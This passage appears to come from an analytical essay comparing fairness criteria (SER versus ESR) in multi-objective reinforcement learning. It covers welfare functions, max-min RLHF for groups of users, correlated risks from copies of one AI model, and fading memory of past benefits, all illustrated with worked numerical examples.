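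Siddique, Li and Cao (2025), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also maximize the Gini welfare of expected returns, and they recommend randomized policies to improve fairness. One of their test problems is conserving two endangered species, the sea otter and the northern abalone that it eats, where fairness means keeping both populations at similar densities. By their formula, a policy that saves only the otters in half of all runs and only the abalone in the other half is as good as one that keeps both at half density every time. A real coast goes through only one run, so ESR seems a better fit.

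One of their algorithms mixes the two criteria. It adds the rewards already collected in a run to the expected future rewards, then applies the welfare function. In their example, the agent has collected (10, 0) and can finish with (0, 10) or (5, 5). The Gini weights are 0.8 for the lower total and 0.2 for the higher. If the agent counted only future rewards, it would choose (5, 5), which scores 5, over (0, 10), which scores 2. When it also counts past rewards, it chooses (0, 10), because the total of (10, 10) scores 10 and the alternative total of (15, 5) scores 7.

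An ESR agent would make the same choice, because nothing random is left. But suppose the agent has collected (10, 10) and can finish with either a sure (4, 4) or a fair gamble between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The algorithm averages the gamble's outcomes before scoring them, so it compares (15, 15) with (14, 14) and chooses the gamble. Under ESR, the gamble scores 12 and the sure option scores 14.

Researchers sometimes confuse the criteria. Siddique and colleagues describe Fan and colleagues' method as SER, although Fan and colleagues say they maximize expected welfare and contrast this with earlier work.

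### Axioms that assume the averaging

Mandal and Gan give an argument for choosing Nash welfare over the other two functions. They propose four axioms for ranking policies:

- Pareto optimality: if a policy gives somebody a higher expected return and nobody a lower one, it ranks higher.
- Anonymity: the ranking doesn't depend on people's names.
- Continuity: if a policy ranks between two others, some blend of those two is exactly as good.
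- Independence with neutrality: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each person's expected returns under them.

With at least four actions in every state, only Nash welfare satisfies all four axioms, up to an increasing transformation. The minimum violates Pareto optimality because it ranks (1, 1) and (1, 5) equally. It also violates the ratio axiom. It ranks (2, 3) above (4, 1), but measuring the second person's reward in units a tenth as large changes the options to (2, 30) and (4, 10) and reverses the order. The product ranks the first option higher in both cases. Gini welfare also violates the ratio axiom.

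These axioms can't help anyone choose between SER and ESR, because they already assume that policies should be judged by their expected returns. The ratio axiom alone shows this. If two policies give everyone the same positive expected return, every ratio is 1, just as when we compare a policy with itself, so the axiom requires the two policies to tie. A coin toss between (9, 1) and (1, 9) would then have to be as good as a certain (5, 5), but ESR with Nash welfare ranks the certain (5, 5) higher.

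A designer could probably restate the axioms for the totals of a single run. The restated axioms would favour Nash welfare as a ranking of outcomes, but they wouldn't determine which version of it to average.

Mandal and Gan also prove that the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives everyone at least $1/n$ of their expected return under the policy that maximizes the minimum. This guarantee is useful for two people, but with 100 people it ensures each only 1% of that return.

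### Language models and the worst-off group

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. According to *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), this method assumes that the annotators' average preferences adequately represent those of diverse users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that if the annotators are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained model reflects an implicit rule for combining preferences rather than the preferences of society.

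*MPO* (2025) describes two common alternatives. One gives each objective its own reward and maximizes a weighted sum, so SER and ESR coincide. The other comes from *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), which proposes learning a separate reward $r_u$ for each group of people $u$ and solving

$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; E\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the user's prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, and the last term is a penalty for moving away from the original model. Because the minimum applies to expected rewards, this is SER.

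Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) call max-min training the de facto framework for fairness between groups with different preferences, and they keep its objective. They worry that the reward model for a small group has little data to learn from. In a test where the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted concise ones, the minority did roughly as well as the majority under max-min training only when its share reached about 20%. Their paper, *SharedRep-RLHF*, lets the groups use a partly common reward model, which raised win rates by up to 20%.

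The formula averages over prompts as well as answers, so a group that always gets good jokes and bad medical advice can count as adequately served. The objective also needs a common zero for the groups' rewards, which the training data don't supply. The reward models predict choices from the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would leave the predictions unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off.

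*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists personalization as another alternative. Giving each user their own answer avoids much of the conflict, but the conflict remains when several people have to share an answer or the model lacks information about whom it is serving.

### One answer for two groups

Suppose an assistant writes a daily notice for two groups of staff at a company. One version gives the groups benefits of (1, 0), another gives (0, 1), and a compromise gives (0.4, 0.4). The welfare function is the benefit to the worst-off group. The last column of the table treats 100 notices as one run and applies the function to the two groups' average benefits.

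| Policy | SER | ESR, one notice | ESR, 100 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first version | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss between the one-sided versions | 0.5 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Alternating between the one-sided versions | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

For a single notice, the coin toss is better under SER and the compromise is better under ESR. If the same people read all 100 notices and care only about their average benefit, the coin toss is better under ESR too. Its score is slightly below 0.5 because 100 tosses rarely split evenly, and the less frequent version appears about 46 times on average. With 16 notices, the coin toss is already better than the compromise.

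Alternating between versions is better still, and it involves no chance. Repeat use is therefore a reason to judge the assistant over a longer period, but not to choose versions at random if the assistant can remember which one it used last.

Max-min training would produce something close to the coin toss. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write each version and $\beta = 0.1$. With the usual penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the best policy gives each version a probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. By symmetry, $r$ is the average of the two groups' rewards, which is 0.5 for each one-sided version and 0.4 for the compromise. The model then writes the compromise only about 16% of the time.

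If the designer instead scores every answer by the reward of the group that likes it least, $r$ is 0 for the one-sided versions and 0.4 for the compromise, which the model writes 96% of the time. This is ESR, with each answer treated as a run. Optimizing it requires only ordinary RLHF with a different reward, so for single answers ESR is at least as easy to optimize as SER. But this scoring requires the groups' rewards to be comparable for every prompt, not just on average.

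### Losses that strike together

Suppose that 100 people each have a benefit worth 1 and a 1% chance of losing it. The losses may be independent, or everyone may lose their benefits at once. In an intermediate case, people belong to ten groups of ten, and each group loses or keeps its benefits together. The welfare function is again the benefit to the worst-off person.

| Losses | SER | ESR | Chance that everybody loses |
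|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.99 | 0.37 | $10^{-200}$ |
| In ten groups of ten | 0.99 | 0.90 | $10^{-20}$ |
| All together | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1% |

Under SER the three cases tie, because each person's expected return is 0.99 in all of them. Under ESR the score is the chance that nobody loses anything, since one loss reduces the minimum to zero. With independent losses that chance is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The common disaster therefore scores much higher under ESR.

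An egalitarian reason for this preference is that a common disaster leaves nobody worse off than anyone else. But many people would think a 1% chance that everybody loses is much worse than the near certainty that only a few do, especially if a society needs the benefit in order to recover.

Additive welfare functions give all three cases the same score because, as with expected logarithmic Nash welfare, the score depends only on each person's own chances, not on whether losses coincide. For example, the expected sum of the square roots of people's returns is 99 in each case. To rank independent losses higher, a planner could apply ESR to a concave function of the total return, such as its square root, which scores about 9.95 for independent losses and 9.90 for the common disaster. But that function ignores how the total is distributed. A planner who dislikes both inequality and large disasters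 has to decide how much each matters, because the two concerns favor opposite rankings here.

This problem is pressing for AI because copies of one model can serve millions of people at once. A hundred doctors who each misjudge 1% of cases will often misjudge different ones. Copies of a model have the same parameters, so if the model has learned something false about a drug, every copy is likely to give the same bad advice. Random sampling varies the copies' answers but doesn't correct the shared error.

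A company can spread the risk by using several separately developed models, or by releasing an update to a tenth of its users at a time. If the chance of an error stayed at 1% for each person, the worst-off score under ESR would count the move from one model to ten as a loss, from 0.99 to 0.90. SER would be indifferent to it. (A gradual release also lets the company catch some errors early, which would lower everyone's risk and count in its favour under SER.)

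### What a designer needs to find out

The scores in these examples depend on what the components represent. A component may stand for a group, as in max-min training. If 1,000 members of each group ask one question each, and the assistant tosses a coin every time, each group's average will be close to 0.5, but about half of its members will get nothing. So the coin toss is fair to groups even within this one batch, but it doesn't protect the worst-off individual.

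A component of the reward vector may also be hypothetical. When only one person reads an answer, the other group's reward represents how its members would have rated it. An answer worth (1, 0) then does not distribute reward unequally between two people, because it has only one reader. A designer who applies ESR to it guards against serving that reader badly, which is a reasonable aim but concerns risk more than equality.

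The choice of criterion also depends on whether the same people return for each run. In one part of their analysis, Mandal and Gan suppose that the same people interact with the learner over many runs and care about their total rewards, so they judge the learner by the lowest total. If the learner alternates between giving two people rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) for 100 runs, the lowest total is 50, whereas adding up the lowest reward in each run would give 0.

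Return visits also reduce the problem of shared risks. Suppose that the 100 people face a fresh 1% risk every day for 100 days, and only each person's average benefit over that period matters. With independent losses, the unluckiest person has about four bad days and averages 0.96. If the losses always strike everyone together, the expected average is 0.99. The gap between the two ESR scores shrinks from 0.62 to 0.03. This result requires the risk to be independent from day to day. If a flaw in a model persists for three months, the risk over those months is closer to a single draw than to 90 independent ones.

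Averages are a poor guide when later benefits can't make up for earlier losses. A dessert next week can compensate someone for missing one today, but medicine next week may be too late. Other people can sometimes make up for a loss too. If one person in 100 loses a benefit that people can divide, the other 99 can each give up 0.01 so that everyone ends up with 0.99. With such sharing, the worst-off score under ESR is 0.99 for independent losses, the same as for the common disaster. A planner who is at all averse to risk in this shared level would then prefer independent losses, because a common disaster leaves nobody able to help.

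Finally, a lottery is easier to defend if people can check it. Someone who receives the unhelpful version of a notice can't tell whether they lost a fair draw or whether the assistant always favours the other group. Even an auditor would need about 200 answers to tell a fair coin from a 60–40 one with reasonable reliability. The draw can also disappear in deployment if operators set a language model to always give its most probable output, since a policy that learned to mix two versions almost evenly might then produce only one of them. The company could hold important draws in public, like a state lottery, but that would be impractical for everyday answers. With ESR, people can judge the result of each run directly.

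### The case for each criterion

Bogomolnaia and colleagues open with an example that suits SER. Ann much prefers oranges to apples, and Bob much prefers apples. Tomorrow they will receive one fruit, an orange or an apple with equal probability. Both have higher expected utility if the whole fruit goes to whoever likes it more than if they cut it in half.

Suppose each person values their favourite fruit at 10 and the other at 2. Halving the fruit gives each of them an expected 3, while giving it whole to the person who prefers it gives each an expected 5. For one day, ESR with the worst-off function picks halving, because the worse-off person gets 1 instead of 0. Over 100 days, with one fruit a day, giving each fruit to the person who prefers it leaves each of them with about 500 instead of 300. Ann would do worse than with halving only if 16 or fewer of the 100 fruits were oranges, which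 is practically impossible.

Repetition supports fairness in expectation because, by the law of large numbers, each person's average benefit approaches its expected value. Dividing the benefits equally every day would leave both people with two fifths less than they could have had, even though their benefits would have evened out over time anyway. When the same people return often, their benefits add up, and the draws are independent, it's hard to see why anyone would object to SER.

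SER also ranks a policy higher when everyone prefers the prospects it offers, and it favors a fair draw in cases like Diamond's, where someone has to go without. These arguments apply even to a single decision, but there they depend on the disputed claim that having had a chance is worth something to the person who lost. If people disagree about the probabilities, the designer also has to choose whose beliefs to use.

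ESR makes the most sense when a decision happens once, its effects are lasting, and sharing is possible. A conservation policy that saves one of two species at random is balanced only on average, which doesn't help the species that is lost. ESR also suits an assistant that drafts a divorce settlement or a treatment plan, since the people affected will live with one result. However, ESR can reject a gamble that everyone prefers, which is easier to accept if the loser would have no way to recover.

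ESR can also handle repeated decisions. Fan and colleagues describe a household assistant that buys groceries for people with different favourite desserts, and its choice each week should depend on whose favourite it bought in previous weeks. If its designer treated the year as one run and applied ESR to the yearly totals, the assistant would take turns. For Ann and Bob, the same approach would give most fruits to whoever likes them better and halve one only when their totals had become unequal.

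The best policy under ESR is often difficult to compute. Fan and colleagues prove that even approximating it is intractable for expected Nash welfare. They imagine an agent that receives items one at a time and gives each to one of $n$ users. Finding the best policy then means dividing a set of indivisible items to maximize Nash welfare, and earlier work had shown that no efficient algorithm can get within a certain constant factor of the optimum in every case (unless P = NP). This hardness result holds even when the environment is deterministic. Under SER, the agent can in effect divide an item by choosing at random who gets it, which makes the problem convex.

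For a system with thousands of users, a designer may therefore have to use SER or a rougher rule even where ESR would be more appropriate. A floor on each run's outcome, or one of the other combined objectives, can limit the resulting inequality, but a floor that depends on each person's total also requires the agent to track those totals.

### How long to remember

Treating a year of service as one run requires a record of what everyone has received. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, point out that this record can grow without limit. The longer the agent operates, the more combinations of totals it has to distinguish.

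They propose letting old benefits fade. If $u_i^t$ is what person $i$ receives at step $t$, the agent keeps

$$Z_i^t = \gamma_p\, Z_i^{t-1} + u_i^t$$

and applies the welfare function to these values. With $\gamma_p = 0$ it considers only the present step, and with $\gamma_p = 1$ it remembers everything. For anything in between, $Z_i^t$ can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma_p)$, however long the agent operates. With $\gamma_p = 0.99$ the limit is 100, a benefit loses half its weight after 69 steps, and the agent behaves roughly as if it remembered the last 100. The record still grows exponentially with the number of people.

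In one experiment, an agent gave out two items per step among ten people, two of whom always had a high need. An agent with no memory kept favouring those two. An agent with full memory treated people much more equally in runs of up to 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 steps it did no better than the agent with no memory. Agents with fading memories learned fair policies at every length, and $\gamma_p = 0.99$ worked well for both the worst-off function and Nash welfare.

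Kumar and Yeoh plausibly attribute the failure of full memory to the growing record, but other causes may have contributed. Each agent trained for a million steps, so at the longest setting it completed only 100 runs. The totals it received as input also kept growing, and dividing them by the length of the run might have helped.

The reward in this experiment could also let the agent neglect someone for most of the run and make up for it just before the end. At each step, the reward's fairness component is the change in the welfare of the remembered benefits. Apart from a constant, these changes add up to the welfare of what the agent remembers at the end, which with $\gamma_p = 0.9$ is only about the last ten steps. Discounting future rewards weakens the incentive to delay, because high welfare early in the run then counts too.

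Kumar and Yeoh defend fading memory partly by citing research showing that people are more inclined to forgive old wrongs. They also give the example of Alice, who is the only user for ten steps before Bob joins. With full memory, the agent might give everything to Bob until he catches up, which seems unfair to Alice because she took nothing from him. If each step has one item worth 1 and the agent gives it to whoever has the lower remembered total, Bob receives the next ten items with full memory and the next five with $\gamma_p = 0.9$.

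Fading memory only halves the mistake, and it would also halve a legitimate claim. If Bob had been there all along and the agent had ignored him, he would also receive five items instead of ten. A better solution for newcomers is to start Bob's record at Alice's level when he joins. The designer can then choose the rate of fading according to how long a loss affects someone. That might be a few weeks for desserts, but the effects of early neglect can last decades in healthcare and education, where Kumar and Yeoh consider full memory especially relevant.
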